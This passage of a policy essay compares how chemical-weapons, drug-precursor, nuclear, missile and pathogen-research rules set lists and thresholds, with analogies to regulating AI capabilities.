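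Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding them to Schedule 1. Russia objected until other governments accepted its own proposal to add further chemicals. The member states approved both proposals on 27 November 2019, according to Costanzi Research. The amendment could take effect only 180 days after the OPCW's Director-General had notified governments, so it entered into force on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2020), 27 months after the attack. These were the first additions in the treaty's history and, according to Chemistry World, included five families of compounds.

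The attack was illegal because the general purpose criterion had always covered Novichoks. But the schedules had not required governments to declare any Novichoks they made or to accept inspections. For more than twenty years, a state could produce a small amount without breaking the specific rules for Schedule 1 chemicals, and the routine system gave inspectors no reason to look for it.

Mirzayanov had published the agents' structures in a book in 2008, so ignorance can't fully explain the delay. A better explanation is that listing a little-known poison would improve monitoring but also tell everyone else that it worked, and any government that knew of the poison had to weigh the two. A public list of techniques for making AI systems dangerous would create the same problem.

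Novichoks were otherwise easy to regulate. The Australian safeguards office (ASNO) found no present or past interest in the chemicals among Australian companies, and therefore no economic cost, according to its *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*. Drafters can list a whole family of chemicals without burdening industry when none of them has a civilian use. Listing whole families also gave the amendment a wide reach. Of the 2,236 scheduled chemicals that governments had declared by the end of 2023, 84 came from the new Schedule 1 entries, according to the NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*.

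### How a drug precursor gets onto the list

Article 12 of the 1988 UN convention sets out how drug precursors come under international control. Either a government or the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent expert body, notifies the UN Secretary-General that a substance may need control. Governments comment, and the INCB assesses the substance. It has to find that illegal drug makers frequently use the substance, and that the resulting drugs cause public health or social problems serious enough to justify international action. It also considers how widely legitimate industry uses the substance, and how easily companies or criminals could replace it.

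The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a group of 53 governments that meets each March, then votes on whether to add the substance to one of two tables. The vote requires a two-thirds majority, and the Commission must accept the INCB's findings on scientific questions. The decision takes full effect 180 days after governments are notified. In October 2016, for example, the United States asked for controls on two fentanyl precursors, NPP and ANPP. The Commission agreed in March 2017, and the controls applied from 18 October, about a year after the request. This was quick for this system, because the request arrived shortly before the annual meeting.

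Much of the lag is deliberate. If drug makers "frequently" use a substance, they already have it in quantity, so an INCB that followed the text closely could never list a precursor before drug makers adopted it. The requirement of frequent use suits cases where substitutes are scarce. It also protects industry from speculative listings, which made sense when most drug precursors were ordinary commercial chemicals.

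Criminals can design a replacement for a listed precursor in less time than the EU takes to list a new one. Publishing a new listing can easily take a year, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), partly because the Commission has to consult the public and then give governments and the European Parliament two months to object.

### Amphetamine: one listing after another

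The Commission's assessment describes a chain of substitutes for BMK, a fragrance and flavouring ingredient that is also the main precursor of amphetamine. The EU has controlled BMK since the 1990s. Around 2010, *designer precursors* began to appear. These are chemicals that producers created to avoid the controls and that have no known legitimate use outside research. Most are simple modifications of a listed precursor, and drug makers can easily turn them back into it.

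| Substance | When it mattered | EU listing |
|---|---|---|
| BMK | The original precursor | 1990s |
| APAAN | First designer substitute that the EU listed | Late 2013 |
| APAA | Emerged in 2018 | 2020 |
| MAPA | Replaced APAA before the EU had listed it | 2020 |
| EAPA | Followed the 2020 listings | 2022 |
| DEPAPD | Followed in turn | 2023 |

Each listing had an effect. Seizures of APAAN dropped sharply after 2013, and those of APAA and MAPA dropped after 2020. But total seizures of designer precursors, including those for ecstasy, fell only temporarily. They dropped from 53 tonnes in 2013 to 7 tonnes in 2015, then rose to 70 tonnes in 2018. After the 2020 listings they fell again, to 17 tonnes in 2021, but reached 41 tonnes in 2022 and 131 tonnes in 2023. By then they made up about 90% of all key precursors that EU authorities seized.

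Seizures are an imperfect measure because they depend on how hard the police are looking and whether they have the power to seize a substance. But the pattern suggests that the 2013 listing disrupted supply for several years and the later ones for perhaps a year. Criminals had apparently learned to prepare the next substitute in advance. It is unknown whether the listings reduced the amount of amphetamine people took, and the EU Drugs Agency (EUDA) considers it impossible to quantify the effect of precursor policy on public health.

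The Commission describes the chemicals in its strictest category as the core molecules of drugs, without which nobody could make them. That may well be true of the core molecules, but the law named particular compounds, which were not themselves necessary. A maker could attach something to the core molecule, ship the resulting unlisted compound, and remove the attachment later. A law on AI would have the same weakness if it named one training method when other methods could produce the same dangerous result.

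Producers can also obtain substitutes from countries that don't control them. In 2020 the EU listed two further BMK substitutes, BMK glycidic acid and BMK methyl glycidate, but they remained widely available because the UN had not listed them.

### Listing whole families

Governments have responded by trying to list substitutes before anyone uses them. In March 2024 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to control a group of chemicals closely related to precursors it had already listed. The INCB counts 16 substances in the group, mostly *esters*. An ester combines an acid with an alcohol, and changing the alcohol yields a new compound with a new name but the same acid part. Listing several esters of one acid at once therefore removes many of the easiest substitutions.

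The INCB had found no evidence of most of these esters in the illegal trade, so they did not meet the convention's requirement that a listed chemical be used in drug production. Every member of the Commission voted to list them anyway. Diplomats can apply a treaty this loosely when no government objects, but a company could sue a national regulator for acting without the evidence its statute requires. For an AI regulator to act before it has such evidence, its statute would have to explicitly allow it.

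International agreements still take time to become national law. American registration duties for one of the 16, which US officials call P2P methyl glycidic acid, began only on 4 May 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Schedules Two Potent Synthetic Opioids in Strictest Ban Category*. Some countries have written broader controls than the UN's. The United States and Canada control families of derivatives with few or no limits, and China introduced similar controls on the esters of two designer precursors on 1 September 2024.

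The EU continues to add individual substances to its controls. The EUDA carried out its first precursor assessments in 2025, and controls on nine chemicals followed on 18 September 2026 (EUDA, 2026). Eight of them are linked to synthetic cathinones, a family of stimulants, and the ninth to amphetamine. On 3 December 2025, the European Commission also proposed replacing both of the EU's precursor regulations. According to *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (Bąkowski, 2026), the Commission wants a system that adapts more easily to the drug market and burdens legitimate companies less.

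The proposal would ban designer precursors in general and let researchers and companies notify the authorities of a legitimate use or apply for a licence. The Commission could list them in three ways:

- It could name each substance, as it does now.
- It could name a family, such as the esters of a given acid, perhaps with a limit on the number of carbon atoms.
- It could publish a chemical formula with the permitted variations, so that anything fitting the formula would be under control. Some countries do this for drugs, but none had done it for precursors when the Commission wrote its assessment.

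Such a family can be defined too broadly. The Commission compared a version covering 110 to 200 substances with one covering 300 to 400. It expected the larger version to go longer without needing changes, but preferred the smaller one, partly because the additional substances were more likely to have legitimate uses.

Identifying listed substances also takes companies time. In the annexes to its assessment, the European Commission estimates that a company needs one or two hours to check whether it sells a newly listed substance if the law gives a CAS number, the standard identifier for a chemical. The other method of identification it tested takes 7 to 12 hours. For 150 substances checked separately, the midpoints of these ranges would give 225 and 1,425 hours of work. Broad descriptions save the regulator from amending the list, but they leave much of the interpretation to law-abiding companies.

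The evidence that family listing works is encouraging but thin. The United States listed fentanyl-related drugs as a class in February 2018, and China followed in April 2019. The Commission cites testimony from the US Department of Justice that new variants then appeared much more slowly. But the department was assessing its own policy, and a slowdown in one family doesn't rule out a move to another. Nitazenes, synthetic opioids with a different structure, spread widely over the following years. The EU's internal reviewers also doubted an estimate that the reform would make precursors 60% less available for drug production. They asked the Commission to substantiate it properly, and the Commission responded by making its caveats more prominent.

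EU governments and the European Parliament's committees set out their positions on 4 November 2026, according to Europa Press' *Los 27 y la Eurocámara fijan posiciones para endurecer la lucha antidroga*. The Brussels Times' *EU Council backs targeting drug precursors in sweeping crackdown* reports that governments support a near-total ban on trading, using or possessing designer precursors. The committees voted 85 to 4 for a similar ban with exemptions for research. They would also let individual countries temporarily restrict an emerging substance that poses a serious or imminent threat, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade*. The European Commission would then have three months to assess whether the whole EU needed a measure. This would shorten the time a new substitute goes unrestricted, without requiring anyone to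 predict it. Negotiations on the final text could begin if the full Parliament raised no objection at its session of 11 and 12 November.

### Laws that name no substance

Since even a long list of chemical families leaves something out, some legislatures have tried catch-all clauses. The EU's existing regulations contain one for unlisted precursors, and the European Commission concluded that it had failed. The clause lets governments give officials powers over suspicious shipments but doesn't require them to, and few have done so. Officials who have these powers struggle to find enough evidence to use them against a chemical that is legal to own. For imports and exports, the clause lets them stop a shipment but not seize it.

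Catch-all laws on finished drugs have gone further, and courts have had to interpret them. The US Federal Analogue Act of 1986 treats certain unlisted drugs as if they were in Schedule I, the strictest American category. To qualify, a substance must have a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. It must also have a similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. The Act applies only to substances intended for human consumption, so it is little use against precursors.

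Nobody has defined "substantially similar" in chemical terms. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado found the Federal Analogue Act too vague to apply to one drug, after the government's own chemists disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough. Other courts have generally upheld the Act and left the question to juries, so two juries can reach different conclusions about the same substance.

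The Supreme Court dealt with a related problem in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had sold "bath salts", a street name for synthetic stimulants, in packets marked as not for human consumption, but had compared them to cocaine when speaking to a buyer. The trial court had told the jury, in effect, that he was guilty if he knowingly sold an analogue and intended people to take it. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also prove either that the seller knew the law controlled the substance, even without knowing which substance it was, or that the seller knew the substance's identity and the features that made it an analogue. In the second case, the seller need not have heard of the Act.

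The Court considered that this knowledge requirement reduced any vagueness problem, because it protects people who commit the offence unknowingly. But a careful chemist who knows exactly what a new molecule is and does can be guilty if a jury later finds it similar enough, while a seller who knows neither the chemistry nor the law can't be. The Act can cover new drugs immediately, but people find out only at trial whether it covers a particular one. ControlAI's draft bill would give AI developers less protection than *McFadden* gives drug sellers, because recklessness would be enough for a conviction.

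The UK chose a wider definition. Shops had been selling "legal highs", and manufacturers replaced each drug that ministers banned with a new one. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 therefore covers anything capable of affecting a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The Act makes it a crime to produce, supply, import or export such a substance for people to take for its effects, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Possession for personal use is legal outside prisons and other places of detention.

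A definition this wide includes beer and coffee, so Parliament exempted alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, ordinary food and medicinal products, along with drugs that other legislation already controls. Approved scientific research is also exempt. The Act still depends on a list, but now of what people may sell. Even a harmless new stimulant is illegal to sell for its effects until ministers exempt it. The older law allowed people to sell a new stimulant, even a harmful one, until ministers banned it.

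The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises the government, warned in 2015 that nobody could prove conclusively that a substance was psychoactive without evidence from people who had taken it. Prosecutors have mostly relied on expert opinion and laboratory tests of how a substance acts on brain receptors. In 2016 the council advised that the Act did not cover "poppers", inhaled chemicals popular in nightclubs, because they affect the brain only indirectly. In 2018 the Court of Appeal put that advice in doubt when it held in *R v Rochester* that an indirect effect could be enough.

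Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, caused the most trouble. Hospitals use it for pain relief, caterers use it to whip cream, and many young people inhaled it from small canisters. In August 2017 two prosecutions collapsed, one of them after a judge at Southwark Crown Court accepted that the gas was an exempt medicine. Later that year, the Court of Appeal held in *R v Chapman* that canisters sold for recreational use were not medicinal products, even though the same gas in a hospital would be. For a few months, sellers and police had good reason to disagree about whether the law covered one of the country's most popular drugs.

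A Home Office review of the Act in November 2018 found that open sale had largely ended, with more than 300 shops no longer selling these drugs, and that use had fallen among the general population. But street dealers had taken over much of the supply, and the review found no such fall among homeless people, who were some of the heaviest users of synthetic cannabinoids. It's hard to say how much of the change the Act caused, because in December 2016 ministers had also banned a large family of synthetic cannabinoids under the older law. The Act worked most clearly against shopkeepers, who had fixed premises and a reason to stay within the law. Large AI companies are more like shopkeepers than street dealers in these respects.

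In November 2023 the government made nitrous oxide a Class C drug under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, against the advice of its own advisory council. This made possession for recreational use a crime for the first time. The accompanying regulations name the gas, which settled whether the law covered it, but they still allow people to make, sell and own it unless they intend someone to inhale it wrongfully or are reckless about whether someone will. Caterers could still use it to whip cream, but sellers now had to consider why each customer wanted it.

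## Nuclear material and missiles: thresholds taken from physics

Every nuclear weapon needs *fissile material*, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains the explosion. Bomb makers have no substitute for it, whereas drug makers who lose one precursor can usually find another. Fissile material is also scarce and expensive to make, and inspectors can weigh it. Nuclear controls therefore come closer than any others to a precise precursor rule, which is why people who want limits on AI often compare computing power to fissile material. Missile controls also start from a physical measurement, the weight of a simple bomb, but governments have found that threshold much harder to keep to.

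### How much material is enough

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Its basic unit is the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". Each material also has a conversion time, the estimated time a government would need to turn it into metal parts for a bomb. For uranium, both depend on the share of uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the element) that matters for weapons.

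| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The quantities allow for material lost in manufacturing, so they are not critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. The times are deliberately pessimistic, since they assume that the government already has the necessary factories, has tested the process and has built the rest of the bomb. Under the IAEA's standard criteria, the quantity determines how large a diversion inspectors must be able to rule out, and the time determines how soon they must be able to detect one.

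A country without nuclear weapons may hold many significant quantities for peaceful use, provided the IAEA can account for them. Inspectors also look for small diversions that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period, so a government can't avoid the threshold by taking a little at a time.

Some critics think the quantities are too high. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should fall by a factor of about eight. If the critics are right, a government could divert enough for a bomb without reaching the IAEA's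 threshold. But Moore estimates that halving the plutonium value would require inspections about twice as often, and the IAEA is chronically short of money. The threshold therefore depends on what member states will pay for as well as on physics.

The list of materials could also be too short. In 1999 the IAEA's board considered two other elements, neptunium and americium. It judged the risk from neptunium to be considerably lower than from uranium or plutonium, and the risk from americium to be practically nil at that time. The agency kept both out of the full inspection system but asked 39 governments how much they held, exported and separated, so that it could watch these possible precursors before anyone had misused them.

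### Why 20% is close to 90%

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors run on fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%. Enrichment to 20% is less than a quarter of the way to 90% on a linear scale.

The enrichment percentage understates how much of the work is done, because enrichment consists of removing uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 20% enrichment there are 4, and at 90% there is 1 for every 9 atoms of uranium-235. Reaching 20% therefore takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach 90%, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). Ordinary reactor fuel takes about two-thirds of that effort, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran’s Nuclear Timetable*.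 A score on an AI benchmark may be just as misleading about how much work remains, but AI researchers have no equivalent formula for correcting it.

The legal line at 20% enrichment is sharper than the physical difference. A stock containing 50 kg of uranium-235 counts as two significant quantities at 20%, but only two-thirds of one at 19.9%. The line was partly a compromise over cost. When the United States began exporting research reactors in the 1950s, its Atomic Energy Commission considered material between 10% and 20% to be of some use for weapons if a buyer had enough of it. The commission still allowed exports up to 20%, in limited quantities, partly because reactors using less enriched fuel would have cost more.

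Several new reactor designs use fuel enriched to just below 20%, which has reopened the question of where the threshold should be. In June 2024, five scientists writing in *Science* warned that the fuel could be used in weapons. They asked Congress to commission a review and suggested a limit of 10% to 12%. The American Nuclear Society replied in its *Open Letter to Science* that the scientists had presented no new information to justify a change, and that the United States should not depart alone from an international standard. According to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, both sides wanted it to carry out a formal risk assessment. A decades-old threshold is valuable because other governments and companies have built their rules and reactors around it, but this also makes a mistake in it hard to correct.

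### Breakout time

Analysts judge how close a country is to a nuclear weapon by its *breakout time*, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. They estimate this from the country's stock of uranium, the enrichment level and the capacity of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich the uranium). For example, an enrichment plant that would take 12 months starting from natural uranium would take about four months with enough reactor-grade uranium in stock, or about five weeks with enough 20% enriched uranium.

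Breakout time became the main measure of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Before an interim agreement in 2013, analysts put Iran's breakout time at 2 to 3 months, partly because it had about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%. The 2015 deal limited enrichment to 3.67%, the stockpile to 300 kg of uranium gas and the number of working centrifuges to 5,060. The Obama administration calculated that these limits extended breakout time to about 12 months. Politicians then argued about whether 12 months was enough.

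Other analysts reached quite different numbers. For the same 5,060 centrifuges, the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives one year in one scenario and 2.9 months in another. The Arms Control Association attributes such gaps to different assumptions about how efficient newer centrifuges are, how many would break, how quickly Iran could rearrange or add centrifuges, and how much material it would waste. Inspectors could count the centrifuges and weigh the uranium, but they couldn't measure what Iran would manage to do in an emergency.

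Breakout time also excludes the time needed to turn the material into a weapon. Former US officials thought this could take about a year, and a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 put the whole process at about two years. Others believe Iran may already have done most of the work on the weapon, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*. Breakout time doesn't measure intent either. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran openly exceeded the limits step by step, and by June 2020 estimates of its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months. The US State Department still judged that Iran was not working on a weapon. Iran seems to have been shortening its breakout time to pressure other governments, which it could do because they were watching that number.

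Iran's breakout time eventually reached zero, and an indicator at zero can't show that a situation has become worse. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* therefore looked beyond the first bomb and estimated that Iran could have material for a fourth after 2.75 months.

### "Especially designed or prepared"

Governments also control the equipment for making fissile material. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty began drawing up an export list in 1971, at meetings chaired by the Swiss official Claude Zangger, and the IAEA has published the list since 1974. It is called the *trigger list* because exporting an item on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards on the nuclear material involved. The list covers nuclear material itself, as well as equipment and material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing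 fissile material. A second group of exporters, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has had its own version since 1978.

On an ordinary reading, "designed" covers equipment made for nuclear work, while "prepared" covers general equipment adapted for it. Most industrial trade is therefore not covered. A pump built for an enrichment plant would be on the list, but a similar pump from a chemical supplier's catalogue would not.

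Iraq took advantage of this gap. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that it had a large secret weapons programme, even though it had joined the treaty and accepted inspections. Iraq had bought machine tools, electronics and other industrial goods from Western companies, and many of these goods were not on the trigger list because they had ordinary uses. One of its enrichment methods was a technique the United States had largely given up soon after the Second World War. A list based on current industrial practice is poorly suited to catching an old, inefficient method, which a government may choose if it cares more about secrecy than cost.

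In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a second list for *dual-use* items, which have both nuclear and other uses. According to the IAEA, the list specifies items that could make a "major contribution" to a nuclear explosive or to nuclear work outside safeguards. Most sales of machine tools, for example, have nothing to do with bombs, so exporting governments have to consider who the buyer is and what the item is for. The list closed part of the gap by bringing back some of the judgement about purpose that a precise threshold avoids.

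Iraq also showed that inspectors could miss a plant that a government had never declared, because they had used their measurements mainly to check that declared material was all there. From 1993 the IAEA developed ways to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. These led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. For example, a government that accepts it must report on its uranium mines, which the older agreements had left out.

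### 500 kg over 300 km

Seven countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members and also covers delivery systems for chemical and biological weapons. Its strictest controls apply to Category I, which includes complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km. Members apply a "strong presumption" against exporting these, and they may not export the factories that make them. Category II includes rockets and drones with the same range but a smaller payload, along with many components, and members have more freedom to approve exports.

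Richard Speier, who helped negotiate the rules, explained the payload and range thresholds in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*. A relatively unsophisticated nuclear weapon weighs about 500 kg, and 300 km is the strategic distance in the smallest regions where governments thought one might be used. The payload threshold is therefore too high to cover missiles built to carry lighter nuclear bombs, or chemical or biological weapons.

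A missile can fly further with a lighter load, so an exporter could advertise one as carrying 600 kg over 250 km when it could also carry 500 kg over 300 km. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) tells governments to take this trade-off into account. It defines range as the maximum the design allows with full tanks, on the best trajectory and with no wind, regardless of any operating restrictions. A drone's range is measured one way, so a drone that normally flies 200 km out and 200 km back has a range of at least 400 km. These definitions make it hard for an exporter to avoid the threshold by advertising a shorter range or limiting the range in software.

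For components, the Annex distinguishes three phrases that drafters elsewhere often use loosely:

- *Specially designed* for missiles means that the item has no other function or use.
- *Designed or modified* means that somebody gave the item properties that suit it to missiles, though it may have other uses. The example is a titanium-coated pump that could also handle other corrosive liquids.
- *Usable in* or *capable of* means only that the item is suitable. Any memory circuit built to military specifications is "capable of" working in a guidance system.

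An exporter can escape the first by finding one innocent use, whereas the third covers a large part of the electronics industry.

### Space launchers and drones

Regulators cannot distinguish a space rocket from a missile by measuring range or payload. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) promises not to impede national space programmes that could not contribute to weapons delivery. But it describes the technology in a space launcher as "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile, and therefore includes launchers in Category I.

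In January 2025 the Biden administration relaxed US policy on exporting launchers, missiles and large drones to certain partners. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) presented this as a way to strengthen allies and the American defence industry. *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the change on space programmes long overdue because US policy had been stricter than the regime required. Van Diepen's *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* warned that it might backfire. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues National Space Transportation Policy* reports that the Trump administration has since ordered another review to allow more launcher exports to allies.

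Drones caused more trouble because the market for them changed. Large drones were rare in 1987, but by the 2010s many armed forces wanted them for surveillance and air strikes, and American manufacturers complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. In 2017 the United States began asking the other members to relax the rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). In July 2020, with the rules still unchanged, it announced that it would treat some Category I drones that could not exceed 800 km/h as Category II. The affected drones included the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*.

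The speed test makes some sense because faster vehicles are generally better at delivering weapons, but speed was not part of the agreed threshold. In September 2025 the United States went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, which the regime does not cover. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the new policy could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia.

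It is unclear whether this has made the spread of dangerous weapons more likely. The Congressional Research Service found no clear evidence that any country was acquiring drones to turn them into cruise missiles, and the research organisation RAND played down that risk in two studies. Van Diepen, a former State Department official, was more worried about the precedent. In 2018 he argued that if members relaxed the rules for drones because armies now used them in ordinary warfare, they could later do the same for ballistic missiles.

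A separate US control on smaller drones began at 30 minutes of flight, a threshold that was outdated by 2026 because it covered most drones on the commercial market. In August 2026 the Commerce Department raised the threshold to three hours for its stricter, national-security controls, as Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* explains. The department left the 500 kg and 300 km thresholds in place.

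### Why the nuclear thresholds lasted

The IAEA's significant quantities for uranium have not changed since at least 1980, although centrifuges have improved enormously. A better centrifuge shortens breakout time but doesn't reduce the amount of uranium a bomb needs. Better bomb designs can reduce that amount, as critics of the thresholds complain, but they have not made nuclear material common in factories. Progress in drones, by contrast, has pushed ordinary products over the regulatory threshold.

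Fissile material is also strictly necessary for a nuclear bomb, whereas a missile is only one way to deliver one. Even a perfectly enforced missile rule would not stop a government from using a crewed aircraft instead.

The two regimes also differ in who does the measuring. The MTCR is voluntary and has no inspectors, so each government classifies its own exports, and the United States could reinterpret the rules by announcement. IAEA inspectors can weigh material and take samples, but only while a government lets them in. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, inspectors spent months unable to verify where the country's highly enriched uranium was, so they could not apply even a threshold as exact as 25 kg.

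## Biological research: rules that depend on an expected result

Weight thresholds can work for uranium, but they are little use for pathogens because a sample too small to see can multiply. Governments therefore began by listing organisms, much as they had listed chemicals. Since 2004 the United States has gradually moved from listing dangerous organisms to listing dangerous results, such as a virus that spreads more easily. Among older fields, this is the closest precedent for regulating AI by its capabilities, because officials have to judge what a project will produce before anyone carries it out.

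### A list of names

The main American list has about 60 *select agents*, which are pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops. Congress ordered the first version in 1996 and tightened the rules after anthrax letters killed five people in 2001. A laboratory that holds a select agent must register, keep it secure and have its staff vetted. Private laboratories must comply too, whereas some other rules on risky pathogen research cover only federally funded work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*.

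A species name is a poor guide to how dangerous a sample is. The anthrax strain that farmers use to vaccinate livestock belongs to the same species as the strain in the 2001 anthrax letters. Regulators exempt weakened strains one by one, and an exemption lapses if somebody restores a strain's ability to cause serious disease. These exemptions make the rules less over-broad but don't extend them to dangerous organisms that aren't on the list. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported accidentally producing a mousepox virus that killed even many vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people and was not a select agent, but the result alarmed biodefence experts.

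### Seven kinds of experiment

In its 2004 report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a committee of the US National Research Council proposed instead that experts review any experiment that would make a vaccine ineffective, create resistance to useful drugs, make a microbe more harmful, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or help turn it into a weapon. The committee also wanted review of experiments that would make a harmless microbe dangerous, which no list of pathogens could cover.

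The government set up an advisory board but did not require such reviews until two experiments caused a public row. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped pay for both projects. H5N1 was already a select agent, so American rules controlled who could hold it but, with narrow exceptions, did not restrict how they could alter it.

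The advisory board saw the work only after both teams had submitted papers to journals. In December 2011 it asked the journals to leave out the details. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

While the board was meeting, the government issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012). "Dual-use" research has legitimate aims but produces results that others could misuse. The policy made funding agencies review research that combined one of 15 agents, all already select agents, with one of seven effects similar to the committee's. A second policy in 2014 made universities responsible for the first review. There were only 105 possible combinations, so a university could check most of its projects quickly, but the policy did not cover work on coronaviruses.

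In October 2014 the White House paused funding for some experiments on influenza and two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". The framework applied to enhanced pathogens that were likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to make many of them seriously ill, rather than to a list of pathogens. It exempted disease surveillance and vaccine development.

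In May 2024 the government merged the two systems and widened them. The merged policy lists nine results of concern for a long list of agents (Category 1) and four for possible pandemic pathogens (Category 2).

| Rule | Organisms | Results | Expectation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules | About 60 listed agents | Very few | None |
| Dual-use policies, 2012 and 2014 | 15 listed agents | 7 | Intended or reasonably anticipated |
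| Enhanced-pathogen framework, 2017 | Any that could become a pandemic threat | More transmissible or more harmful | Reasonably anticipated |
| 2024 policy, Category 1 | All select agents and many others | 9 | Reasonably anticipated |
| 2024 policy, Category 2 | Any that could become a pandemic threat | 4 | Reasonably anticipated |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | 7 | Intended, or a substantial risk |

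### From review to prohibition

Universities had prepared for the 2024 policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. It also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes an organism more dangerous. In July, *Science* reported that NIH had suspended dozens of pathogen studies, including some on tuberculosis.

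The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It describes itself as a shift from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. It prohibits federal funding for research on any biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven results and is capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. A project that merely could produce such a result needs a review by a new independent body to confirm that it falls outside the ban. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition on such research. But the ban is a condition of federal funding, so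 Congress would have to pass a law to stop privately funded work.

The ban also does not cover purely computational research, including using software to design new organisms, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. Anyone who proposes to make such an organism in a laboratory must go through the same assessment as other researchers. The policy has no rule for general-purpose AI models, although AI developers test whether their models help novices do laboratory work.

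### "Reasonably anticipated"

The 2024 policy defined a result as reasonably anticipated if experts in the field would generally expect it to occur with "a non-trivial likelihood". Those experts did not have to be confident, but a result that was "technically possible, but highly unlikely" did not count.

It's unclear whether the ferret experiments would have met that test in advance. H5N1 had been infecting people since 1997 without evolving to spread among them, and some virologists doubted that it ever could. A panel asked in 2010 might have called the result highly unlikely. But the teams thought it plausible enough to spend years on, and NIH thought the work worth funding. Experiments like these are hard to classify because scientists do them to settle questions on which experts disagree.

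The dual-use policies avoided the problem by also covering research that *aimed* to produce a listed effect. Fouchier and Kawaoka were looking for a virus that could spread between mammals, so their odds of success wouldn't have mattered. Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight* reproduces the 2024 wording for Category 1, which covers work that "is reasonably anticipated to result, or does result" in a listed outcome. Taken literally, this would have let a team try an experiment that was unlikely to succeed without review, and the policy would have applied only if it succeeded. The 2026 policy closes that gap with the word "seeks". ControlAI's draft bill for the UK likewise prohibits training designed to improve a listed skill, even if the training is unlikely to work.

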